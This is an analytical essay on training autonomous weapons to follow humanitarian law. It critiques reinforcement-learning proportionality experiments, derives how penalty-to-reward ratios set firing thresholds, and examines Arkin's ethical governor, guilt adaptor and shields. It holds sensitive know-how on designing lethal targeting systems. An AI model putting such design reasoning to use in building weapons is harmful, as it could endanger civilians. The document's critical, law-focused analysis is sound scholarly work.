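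SARSA's result is very poor, since guessing at random between the two labels would be right about half the time. If the SARSA agent faced the same table of answers as the Q-learning agent, a program that always answered "proportional" would have scored 34 out of 54, or 63%, in the physical version. Maathuis attributes the failure to too little exploration and to bootstrapping, or updating estimates from other estimates that may be wrong. Maathuis still suggests that SARSA could be an advantage where time is short and the rules are simple, but the paper's figures do not support this, because learning quickly is no use if most of the answers are wrong.

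The SARSA figures also do not fit together. An agent that is right 44% of the time, at +10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one, earns on average

0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2

per decision. Its total must then be negative on average, however many decisions an episode contains, and the occasional random answers barely change the sum. Yet the reported total is +48. The paper does not comment on the mismatch, and until someone resolves it, neither number is a sound basis for comparing SARSA with other methods.

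SARSA's reward levelled off at about the same height as Q-learning's, and after about as many episodes. A legal reviewer who saw only the two reward curves would have judged both agents successful.

### Copying a table

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the agents could handle new situations. The 20 and 34 states in the first test add up to 54, as do the 22 and 32 in the second. Maathuis tested the Q-learning agent on the same states it had met in training and describes no test on new ones. The companion paper likewise reports PPO's success across "all 54 scenarios" and acknowledges possible overfitting, meaning that the agent may have learned its training cases without being able to handle others.

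A test on unseen states would have made little sense, because these agents cannot apply what they learn about one state to another. Suppose an agent has learned that an attack with medium loss of life and low military advantage is disproportional. A newly trained lieutenant would see that the same attack with high loss of life is disproportional too, but the agent would not, because the second attack has its own row in the table, and that row favours neither label until the program has scored an answer there. When Maathuis writes that PPO "seamlessly generalizes" to psychological harm, this can only mean that the same settings worked when PPO learned the second set of answers.

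Reinforcement learning was not needed for this task either. *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses a method that starts with random lists of 54 answers, combines and alters them, and keeps those that best match the experts' answers. The method recovered all 54 answers for physical harm and 52 when psychological harm was included. In the system dynamics paper, Maathuis used no learning and had the program look up each answer in the expert table. A programmer with the table can do the same, and the program's only mistakes will be those already in the table.

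Learning would be worthwhile if it produced good answers beyond the cases the experts had settled. Maathuis proposes this as the next step, with neural networks in place of tables and with noisy or incomplete information during training. Maathuis and Scharringa (2025), in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, had already tried a model that combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, which handles categories without sharp boundaries, such as "high". The model chose correctly between proportional and disproportional 72% of the time for physical harm and 64% when psychological harm was included. These scores can't be compared directly with the perfect ones because the model used a different scale of military advantage, but they give no reason to assume that accuracy would stay at 100% without a complete table.

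The task also leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning different from ordinary classification. The program draws the next state at random, so an answer has no effect on what comes next. The discount factor therefore does not affect which answer is better. With γ at zero, the settled values would be 10 and −10, and the gap would still be 20. In war, by contrast, an attacker who holds fire may get a better chance an hour later, when the market next to the target has closed, or may lose the target for good. The agent also cannot wait, choose a smaller bomb or give a warning, so the experiment does not test the duties of precaution.

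Most importantly, the agent gains nothing from an unlawful attack. The description of the attack includes its military advantage, but the agent earns no points for achieving it. The agent earns 10 points for answering "disproportional" whenever the experts would, even if the attack would have won the battle. Maathuis's experiments therefore cannot show whether a penalty would keep a weapon that earns points for destroying its targets from attacking unlawfully.

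### The judgement comes before the reward

The scoring program must already have the right answer before it can give +10 or −10. People therefore make the whole legal judgement about whether harm is excessive when they write the expert rule, before training begins. If the experts had swapped the two labels throughout, the Q-learning agent could have learned the reversed table just as well and scored 100% on it.

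Maathuis writes in the SARSA and PPO paper that basing rewards on the law's comparison of harm and advantage ensures that the policies are "aligned with humanitarian norms". The scores do not establish this, because they measure agreement with a table, and only legal argument can settle whether the table agrees with the law. Neither paper prints the table, names the experts or reports how often they disagreed. The Q-learning paper traces its data to earlier work by Maathuis and two colleagues on cyber operations. A reviewer would want to know whether the same answers are meant to apply to both an attack on a computer network and an air strike on a town.

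An earlier paper, *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), suggests how such rules might arise. In it, Maathuis calls an attack proportional if its military advantage is at least as great as the civilian harm multiplied by a threshold. The threshold determines how much harm a given advantage can justify, but the paper assigns it no value, so the formula alone cannot determine whether an attack is proportional. Maathuis and Scharringa acknowledge the difficulty when they call "excessive" a "mysterious concept" that involves subjectivity and depends on context.

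People also have to make judgements before an attack reaches the agent. Somebody must decide whether twelve expected deaths are "medium" or "high", and neither experimental paper defines these levels in numbers. Every attack in the same row gets the same answer, so if "high" has no upper limit, forty deaths and four thousand are treated the same. A broken garden wall and a demolished hospital are both recorded as "yes" under damage to civilian objects. A designer could add finer levels, but each addition multiplies the number of rows the experts have to answer, and ten levels for each of the four attributes would produce 10,000 rows.

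The four attributes also don't record whether the target is a military objective, so the agent cannot distinguish a lawful attack from one aimed at civilians. If someone described the deliberate bombing of a crowd as causing limited harm and bringing a high military advantage, the agent might well label it "proportional". The experiments assume that somebody has already applied the rule of distinction correctly.

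*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the contextual judgement that lawful decisions on proportionality need. Maathuis's design shows how this might happen. The experts judged a row of four coarse labels, perhaps years earlier. A commander who accepts the agent's answer applies that judgement to a particular street that the experts never considered.

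### What counting psychological harm changes

Comparing the two versions shows the designer's role. Protocol I refers to "injury to civilians" without specifying whether this includes mental injury. If an attack would physically hurt few people but traumatise much of a town, somebody using the first version would enter its injury level as low, but with the second they might enter it as high, and the agent might then give a different answer.

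The agent contributes nothing to this change. It has no information about anyone's state of mind, only a letter that stands for low, medium or high. Both versions consist of 54 rows with one correct answer each, although Maathuis describes the second as more complex and more demanding for the agent. The added complexity is in the experts' work. Whoever chooses between the versions takes a position on a disputed legal question before the agent earns any points, and a score of 100% on either version cannot show that the position was right.

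The answers can vary even when the definition is fixed. Including psychological harm raises the number of disproportional states from 20 to 22 in the Q-learning paper and from 20 to 24 in the system dynamics paper, a difference neither paper mentions. At least two kinds of attack must therefore be lawful according to one table and unlawful according to the other, although both tables come from the same author in the same year, and an agent trained on either table could reach 100%.

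The system dynamics paper also reports that including psychological harm in its simulations makes proportional outcomes less frequent, a statistically significant difference. The simulations draw on two tables that already differ, so the result follows from what the experts put in and is not a finding about war or civilians.

### What a reviewer can take from the papers

The experiments show that if experts can state a rule completely, for every combination of a small number of facts, then rewards and penalties can train an agent to reproduce it without error. Within those narrow limits, a machine can apply part of the law consistently.

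A reviewer could also check all 54 learned answers against the experts' answers in an afternoon, and two lawyers who disagree about proportionality could point to the row on which they differ. Comparing the results under two definitions of harm shows which answers depend on the definition, and a state could use that comparison to decide its policy before it builds anything. These benefits depend on the table being small. The neural networks that Maathuis proposes could accept far more detailed descriptions of an attack, but nobody could then check every possible input.

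A reviewer would need a different kind of test for a system meant for use in the field, with attacks that were not in the agent's training, described in the detail a commander would have, and answers from several lawyers working independently. Maathuis and Chockalingam (2023) came somewhat closer to this with an earlier probabilistic model, in *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. They demonstrated it on three cases drawn from real incidents and published scenarios. Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but real incidents contain awkward details that a table of four attributes leaves out.

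### Rewarding distinction

It is harder to find a comparable experiment on distinction, one that gives points for attacking lawful targets and penalties for attacking protected persons. Combat simulations train agents by reward, but for other purposes. In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent commands units on a map of hexagons, and the reward balances defeating the enemy and occupying urban areas against preserving its own force. None of those aims concerns civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests existing language models' targeting decisions against humanitarian law but does not train the models to make better ones.

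An experiment on distinction would have an advantage over Maathuis's because the designers of a simulation already know who is a civilian. They could score many of the agent's choices without asking experts to weigh lives against military gains. The agent would have to work out each person's status while earning points for the enemies it hit.

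## How large the penalty must be

A weapon trained with rewards for hitting enemies will often be unable to distinguish an enemy from someone who isn't one. Whether it learns to fire in such cases depends on how large the penalty for a mistake is relative to the reward for a hit.

### The penalty as a price

Suppose the weapon gains G points for attacking a lawful target, loses L points for attacking a protected person (anyone the law shields from attack), and scores zero for holding fire. Let p be the probability that the person is a lawful target, given everything the sensors register. The expected score for attacking is

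pG − (1 − p)L

A system that maximises its expected score attacks whenever this is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 100, the threshold is 100/110, or 0.909. Raising the penalty to 1,000 moves it to 0.990.

| Penalty L, with G = 10 | Attack if p is above | Share of attacks at the threshold that hit a protected person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
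| 1,000 | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

If a correct attack earns 10 points and the penalty L is 100, the reward for ten correct attacks offsets the penalty for one attack on a protected person. The designers have therefore valued that person's life at ten correct attacks. The threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, so a reward of 1,000 with a penalty of 10,000 gives the same threshold as 10 and 100. If a developer announces a penalty of a million points, a reviewer can't judge its effect without also knowing the reward.

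No finite penalty brings the threshold to 1. With an unlimited penalty, the weapon would attack only if p were exactly 1, and since sensors never give complete certainty, it would never fire. Designers who want a weapon that ever fires must accept some chance that it will kill a protected person, and the ratio of L to G determines how large that chance can be.

The designers also choose the score of zero for holding fire. If they add a penalty M for letting a combatant escape, the threshold for firing becomes L/(G + M + L). With G at 10, L at 100 and M at 90, it falls from 0.909 to 0.5. The weapon will then fire at a target that is only slightly more likely than not to be a combatant, even though the penalty for killing a civilian has not changed.

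### When lawful targets are rare

A classifier's accuracy differs from p. In an invented example, a district has 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 civilians. Of the 68 people flagged, 19 are combatants, so the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is about 28%.

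A weapon with a threshold of 0.909 should therefore hold fire on everyone the classifier flags. To meet that threshold while still flagging 19 combatants, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than two of the 980 civilians. With a penalty of 1,000, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,000.

The weapon will hold fire only if its training reflected how rare combatants are. If half the people in the training simulation were combatants, the same flag would be right 95% of the time there, and a penalty of 100 would train the weapon to attack everyone it flags. In the district, that policy would kill 19 combatants and 49 civilians. The designers' scoring rule would give this result −4,710 points, but the weapon would not learn from it because scoring ended with training. A reviewer therefore has to check the mix of people in the simulation as well as the size of the penalty.

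Requiring a second flag before the weapon fires can help. If the errors on separate looks are unrelated, a person flagged twice is a combatant 88% of the time, rising to 99% after three flags. In practice the errors are likely to be related, because a hoe that resembles a rifle in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

More observation also doesn't help if the weapon would detect the same thing whether the target is military or civilian. Haque's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, published in Just Security, describes how coalition aircraft bombed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul in September 2015, killing four people. Drones had watched the houses for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition's report interpreted as "access control". Haque points out that evidence equally consistent with military and civilian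 use brings an attacker no closer to verifying a target, which in the formula means that p does not change.

### Trading a life for later gains

The threshold formula assumes that each attack has no effect on later ones. When attacks are linked, a reward maximiser may kill someone it has correctly identified as a civilian. Suppose that shooting a villager would draw twenty fighters out of a bunker to help him. Without discounting, the weapon loses 100 points for killing the villager and gains 200 for killing the fighters, while sparing him earns nothing. Training therefore favours killing him, even though his p is zero.

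A penalty above 200 would prevent this particular trade. To prevent all such trades, the penalty must exceed everything the weapon could gain from one civilian's death. If that could be as many as 200 targets at 10 points each, L must be above 2,000, which also raises the threshold for doubtful targets above 0.995. The same penalty would then apply both to attacks aimed at people known to be protected, which are never lawful, and to attacks made under some doubt, which may be lawful. Designers could use a separate, much larger penalty for attacks in which the evidence clearly showed that the target was a civilian. The scorer would then have to judge the evidence in each case as well as check the simulation's list of civilians.

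Adding up the points also hides violations from anyone who reads only the total. A mission with 90 correct attacks and no civilian deaths scores 900, the same as a mission with 100 correct attacks and one dead civilian.

The rule of distinction does not allow such offsetting. For example, Dinstein writes in *Distinction and Loss* that an attack whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians is illegal even if the attacker has every reason to believe it will shatter morale.

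Proportionality involves weighing, so a score that subtracts points for incidental deaths from points for military advantage has roughly the right form. But the rule applies to each attack separately and counts only the "concrete and direct" advantage anticipated from it. A score totaled over a whole mission can credit an excessive strike with everything it makes possible later, including gains too remote for the rule to count.

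### What a single reward can express

Even with a cleverer reward, a designer often cannot avoid trading civilian deaths against destroyed targets at a fixed rate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines tasks with several objectives, such as destroying targets and sparing civilians. It considers Markovian rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the present state and action. The paper proves that if any single reward of this kind ranks all policies as the designer wants, then a fixed weighting of the separate objectives, which sets the rate of exchange between them, gives the same ranking.

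An invented example shows what this excludes. Three policies have these average results per mission:

| Policy | Targets destroyed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 2 |

A commander sets a limit of one incidental death per mission and wants as many targets as possible within it, so policy B is best. If each target is worth 1 point and each death subtracts w points, policies A, B and C score 10, 20 − w and 30 − 2w. B beats A only if w is below 10 and beats C only if w is above 10, so no value of w makes B score highest.

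Skalse and Abate prove the same for strict priorities, such as "minimise civilian harm first, and consider military gain only to break ties". Apart from trivial cases, no single reward can express either kind of ranking.

A designer can still write a reward that makes any one policy optimal, as long as that policy always does the same thing in the same state. The impossibility result concerns the ranking of all the other policies. That ranking matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

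Two further results in the same paper bear on weapons. An ordinary reward maximiser ranks a policy that causes one death on every mission equally with a policy that has a 1% chance of causing a hundred, because the average is the same. A commander might much prefer to avoid the risk of a massacre. But with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second reward can turn the first reward's totals into a risk-averse measure that works across all possible sequences of events. The other result concerns instructions about what must remain possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. A duty to stay able to call off an attack has this form. A designer can find an ordinary reward that captures such an instruction in any one known environment, but in general no reward captures it in every environment.

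Rules that require consistency cause a different difficulty, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) analysed. Suppose a weapon guards two gates and may warn people with either a light or a siren, provided that it uses the same signal at both gates. If the two consistent policies, light at both and siren at both, tie for the highest total reward, V, then the totals of the two mixed policies must add up to 2V, because they use the same four rewards in different pairs. Neither mixed policy can exceed V, so both must equal V, and the weapon earns as much for inconsistent warnings as for consistent ones. The designers could include the earlier signal in the weapon's input, but for longer histories the number of cases grows so fast that learning from such rewards becomes impractical.

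Abel and colleagues also give designers algorithms that, for any environment with a finite number of states, determine whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it. They tested these on a small grid where an agent walks towards a goal near a fire and sometimes slips sideways. They wanted the agent to be extremely cautious around the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, produced behaviour that, on average, did not quite match this. A reward computed from the desired behaviour produced that behaviour quickly.

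The computation requires a complete model of the environment. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A penalty that produces acceptable conduct in a simulated desert may therefore need to change for a simulated town, and there may be no single penalty that works in both.

### Capping harm instead of pricing it

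A constrained decision process measures military gain and civilian harm separately. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm stays below a fixed limit. In the example above, it would choose B over A and C. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms for such tasks already exist. In one common method, the designers choose the limit and the algorithm finds the penalty during training, raising it while the measured harm is over the limit and lowering it while the harm is under.

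A cap on civilian harm expresses the commander's intention more directly than a penalty does, and a larger military gain does not raise it. But the standard cap limits average harm. If the limit is one civilian death per hundred missions, the weapon may still shoot the villager outside the bunker on the one mission where his death brings the largest military gain. A cap of zero, like an unlimited penalty, rules out any attack under doubt, because every such attack adds to the expected harm. A cap also differs from a rule that blocks a particular action outright, although engineers call both constraints.

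A limit on average harm therefore suits proportionality better than distinction, but it still does not check each attack separately, and somebody has to choose the limit.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

A weapon that fires at 0.99 confidence will sometimes kill civilians by mistake, but this alone does not make it unlawful. Soldiers also act under doubt, and the law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces this standard, known as the Rendulic Rule, to a war crimes judgment called the Hostages Case. The disagreement is over how much doubt is acceptable.

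The Protocol's presumption of civilian status applies "in case of doubt", but the Protocol does not specify how much doubt is required. Haque sets out the main readings, which have different implications for the score.

| When doubt rules out an attack | Who takes this view | What it implies for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever there is any | The Netherlands, Spain, the Special Court for Sierra Leone | Taken literally, no finite penalty is enough |
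| When it is substantial, unless holding back endangers troops or their position | The United Kingdom, France | It drops when friendly forces are at risk |
| At a level that depends on the possible harm and the target's value | The ICRC | It moves with L and G |
| When it would stop a reasonable attacker | Many military lawyers | It depends on the circumstances |
| Always, without a clear preponderance of reliable evidence; above that minimum, at a level that varies | Haque | It moves, but never drops to 0.5 or below |

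The United States is not bound by the Protocol, and the 2015 edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. One reason it gave was that a presumption might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians, as Nasu and Watts recount in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts in Articles of War by specialists in military law. In July 2023 the department reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised manual also allows attacks by those who "have some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians.

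The Department of Defense presented the new edition as giving greater clarity, but critics thought it left out the most important part, which was the degree of certainty needed to overcome the presumption. Van Coller surveys their objections in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. Cox argued that nobody could sensibly advise a commander to apply the presumption without that standard, since targeting almost always involves doubt. Corn thought its absence undermined the presumption's value. Others questioned whether customary law contains such a presumption at all. Van Coller would drop the word "presume" and have forces treat a doubtful person as a civilian until a good-faith decision removes or lessens the doubt. This makes holding fire the default, but it does not specify how much the doubt must lessen.

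Schmitt, a scholar at the US Military Academy, welcomed the change and rejected the demand for a fixed standard. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), he argues that attackers seldom apply a single threshold of certainty. They may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would cause more harm. He adds that attackers should give the target less weight if the attack may not bring the intended advantage.

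The formula L/(G + L) behaves in much the same way. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.952 if a target's value falls from 10 to 5 because the advantage has only an even chance of occurring. A more valuable target lowers the threshold. Reward training therefore produces a sliding scale by default, which is consistent with Schmitt and the ICRC on this point.

However, the formula sets no lower limit on the threshold as the target's value rises. With the same penalty and an enemy general worth 1,000 points, the threshold drops to 0.091, and the weapon would fire on a one-in-ten chance that the person is the general. Haque's minimum would forbid that, and it is hard to see how a reasonable attacker could do it. Designers can keep the threshold fixed by raising the penalty in step with the reward, but then the penalty for killing a farmer mistaken for a general is a hundred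 times the penalty for killing a farmer mistaken for a private. Nothing in the law supports valuing the farmer's life by the rank of the person he resembles. A more natural solution is a separate minimum probability, below which the weapon may not fire whatever the target is worth.

### A threshold that people can inspect

The best argument for scoring is that somebody has to write the numbers down. The coalition's report on the Razzo strike cited "a level of confidence" in the target but gave no figure, and concluded that the targeting process remained sound. Military instructions use phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", which two officers can apply differently. With a reward function, a lawyer can calculate the threshold before the weapon enters service, object that 0.909 is too low, and ask for a higher one.

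Human performance is also a weak reason for refusing to consider such a system. Haque cites the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They also found that many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence. This record weakens the assumption that leaving the standard unstated protects civilians better, though it does not make any particular threshold lawful.

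Setting a fixed number also removes some discretion. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the law of targeting as open-textured, leaving significant room for commanders' judgement. If the ratio of L to G is too low, every weapon trained with it repeats the error, whereas a careless officer's error may stay within one unit.

Moreover, the lawyer inspects the scoring rule, whose formula describes an ideal maximiser that knows the true value of p. A trained network may never calculate a probability, and if it behaves as though it were 95% sure when it is right only 70% of the time, its real threshold is far below the one on paper. The information it receives may also be wrong, and even a threshold of 0.99 offers little protection to a family whose house is mislabelled in the database. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Leins and Durham ask who is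 responsible for the accuracy of satellite images and other data that armed forces obtain from private companies, and what happens when someone has tampered with them.

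## Rules placed outside the reward: governors, constraints and guilt

A weapon trained by reward can learn to attack unlawfully if the expected reward exceeds the expected penalty. Designers can instead put the rule in a separate program that checks each proposed attack and blocks any that the rule forbids, however large the reward. The best-known example is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated in simulation in 2009 with US Army funding.

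### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a component added between a robot's control system and its motors and weapons. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe range of speeds. The control system proposes an action. If the action is lethal and breaks a rule, the governor replaces it with inaction or a permissible alternative and reports the broken rule to the operator. The robot can then plan again.

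The governor stores prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. Each has a description for people to read and a logical condition for the program to evaluate. For example, one description says that cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art, is protected from attack. The program blocks the attack if this condition is true:

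TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The first part means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception system classifies the target, for example as a combatant, and gives a number for how certain the classification is. The program compares this number with a threshold that people set before the mission. Unlike in reward training, the target's value doesn't change the threshold.

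In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the logic need not be deep because in many cases the rules are so explicit. Yet even this short rule changed when it was turned into a condition. The description protects the building, while the condition blocks attacks on anything near it, including a tank parked beside a church. Writing the condition also required someone to decide how close counts as near.

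The governor allows an attack only if it passes these checks in order:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. The certainty of the identification is above the threshold. If it is too low, the robot can take steps to raise it.
3. No prohibition applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
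4. At least one obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. The program can find a way to attack with an acceptable level of civilian harm.

The fourth check makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. If no instruction calls for an attack, the robot holds fire.

For the fifth check, the prototype used a table with five levels of military necessity. It allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The designers called these values purely hypothetical, but the table's structure also matters. Because it set no limit at level 5, the program could never find the harm excessive for a target of the highest importance.

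The program then considers the most effective weapon. It discards release positions that would breach a prohibition and finds the least harmful of the remaining positions. If that harm is within the table's limit, it approves the attack. Otherwise, it moves on to a less effective weapon.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin and colleagues describe a simulation, loosely based on a real event, in which a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The designers had set the control system to attack any enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and reported the reason.

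In another simulation, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The program chose a 500-pound bomb and a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. According to the invented weapon statistics, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles, each of which had a 20% chance of success and could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59% chance of success.

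The program never evaluated the missiles because it stops at the first weapon that passes. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, which may not be the least harmful way to attack the target. A commander might reasonably have rejected the missiles as too unreliable, but Article 57 requires the attacker to compare them with the chosen weapon.

In both simulations, the governor worked with correct facts. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assume that "accurate target discrimination with associated uncertainty measures can be achieved", even in the confusion of battle. They admit that this is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but expect machines to outperform people eventually because machines can have more sensors, process data faster and draw on information from many vantage points. The simulations are therefore evidence that the program applies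 its rules to the facts it receives, but not of how often those facts would be right in a real town.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, explains that such constraints are attractive because if a program satisfies one, a particular state is mathematically certain never to occur. This guarantee applies to states as the program represents them. If the robot classifies a farmer as a combatant with confidence above the threshold, "TargetDiscriminated" is true, and no rule about farmers will stop the attack.

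Nallur also writes that no known governor could perform the inference needed to assess proportionality. The prototype's table is consistent with this, because whoever filled it in made the judgement beforehand, as Maathuis's experts did. Nallur adds that designers have to choose the rules in advance, so such a system handles unforeseen situations badly. Requiring an obligation to attack helps only partly. A program with a rule about hospitals and an order to attack convoys may still have no rule that covers an unmarked clinic in a parked bus.

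### Guilt as a running total

The governor will sometimes approve an attack that does more damage than predicted, so Arkin and Ulam designed another component, the ethical adaptor, to respond when this happens. Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the laboratory modelled guilt because psychologists recognise that it can lead people to change their behaviour constructively. The robot's guilt is only a number, and Arkin and colleagues state that they don't mean the robot feels anything.

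After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors, reports by troops on the ground and other intelligence. If the damage exceeds the earlier estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the guilt total. Criticism from operators can also raise it. The amount added is

a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ − θ)

Each β (beta) measures one kind of damage, and each σ (sigma) is its weight. The operator's input supplies τ (tau), and θ (theta) is a guilt threshold for the robot, set at the start of the mission. The factor a depends on the importance of the mission: 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily for the demonstration:

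| Kind of damage | Weight σ |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

In the simulation, an uncrewed helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then find two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor counts each underestimate as one step. With τ and θ left out, as in the published calculation, the added guilt is

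0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor withdraws the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with Hellfire missiles, and again more noncombatants are hurt than estimated. The total reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until someone reviews its actions after the mission or an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility.

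The adaptor acts only after harm has occurred. The bomb had already killed two people when the adaptor first intervened, and there were more casualties before it disabled the remaining weapons. It might have prevented a third such attack.

The weights also make the robot respond mainly to its mistaken predictions. Of the 77 points before scaling, the deaths contribute 2 and the underestimates contribute 75. If the robot had correctly predicted thirty civilian deaths and the target's importance allowed them, those deaths would add at most 22.5 points on the same mission, and nothing if guilt accrues only when damage exceeds the estimate. This makes some sense for a component meant to catch bad estimates, but it means that a low guilt total is no evidence that few civilians died.

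The factor for importance is harder to defend. The same misjudged strike adds 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so disabling all the weapons would take two such strikes on the first mission and three on the second. The value of the target already affects how much harm the governor allows, and the importance of the mission then reduces the penalty for harm beyond that limit.

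The adaptor responds to guilt only by removing weapons, whereas a penalty in reward training changes which actions the system learns to prefer. The design does not make the robot choose targets so as to avoid guilt, and it leaves the robot's faulty method of estimating damage unchanged. Arkin and colleagues proposed that a review after the mission could add new prohibitions, but they had not built such a review. They also suggested that reinforcement learning might one day set the adaptor's numbers.

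The governor and the adaptor complement each other when the robot misjudges civilian harm. An overestimate makes the governor more likely to block the attack, while an underestimate makes guilt more likely to accumulate. However, the adaptor can correct an underestimate only if someone or something detects the actual damage. A drone that bombs a building from high altitude, with no troops nearby to search the rubble, may record no guilt.

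### Legal tests with learned inputs

The governor's rules are easy to read, but a programmer could not write rules for recognising every vehicle or predicting every blast. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose using machine learning for those tasks and explicit formulas for the legal tests. They had not built or tested the system when they presented this position paper at the 2022 COINE workshop on norms and ethics in systems of software agents.

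The system first lists the available decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a method of attack. Learned components predict the possible results of each decision and how likely each result is. Another learned component rates each result by how far it serves or damages values such as military advantage and civilian life. This component is trained on examples in which people have given results a numerical score for each value. The system then averages the ratings, weighted by probability, to obtain the expected military advantage and the expected incidental harm.

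The rest consists of written tests. A decision passes the proportionality test if

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Another test picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. A third implements the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a similar advantage. The system also filters out weapons that treaties ban and decisions that would not achieve the commander's goals. It ranks whatever passes every test by military advantage.

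In an invented example, an attack has an advantage rated 20, a 90% chance of causing no civilian harm and a 10% chance of causing harm rated 50. The expected harm is 5, so the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.25, and the attack passes if the limit p is 0.3. A lawyer can see the ratio and the limit, and object that averaging hides a one-in-ten chance of a disaster. The test also applies to each decision separately, so later successes cannot offset an excessive attack.

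However, the paper gives no value for p. Whoever chooses p makes the same value judgement as the designers of a reward. The people who rate the training examples also influence the outcome, because doubling every rating for civilian harm has the same effect as halving p.

A more serious gap is that Kwik and colleagues describe verifying the target as a step in lawful targeting but include no separate filter for distinction in their list of components. An attack on civilians could pass the proportionality test if its expected advantage were high enough, unless the component that generates the options excluded it. They acknowledge that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible sooner.

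Kwik and colleagues argue that the learned parts need not be as transparent as the legal tests, because the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders estimate harm and advantage. They would check the learned parts statistically and the legal tests by formal and legal analysis. A reviewer could then reject a wrong formula without running any simulations. But a correct formula does not make up for bad estimates. The log might record that 0.25 was below 0.3 even though the neural network that produced the 0.25 had missed a school.

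### Shields, supervisors and restraining bolts

Researchers have also built rules into the training process. One method is shielding, which computer scientists introduced in 2018. A shield is a program that holds a formal statement of a rule and stops the learning agent from taking actions that would break it. It can operate during and after training.

What the agent learns depends partly on when designers add the block. If they add a governor only after training, the trained policy may keep proposing unlawful attacks, and the governor is the only protection against them. If a shield blocks every violation during training, the agent never receives a penalty for one, so it may not have learned to avoid violations if the shield later fails or someone switches it off. Designers who want the agent to learn to avoid violations, and also want a block in case it attempts one, need to use penalties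 as well.

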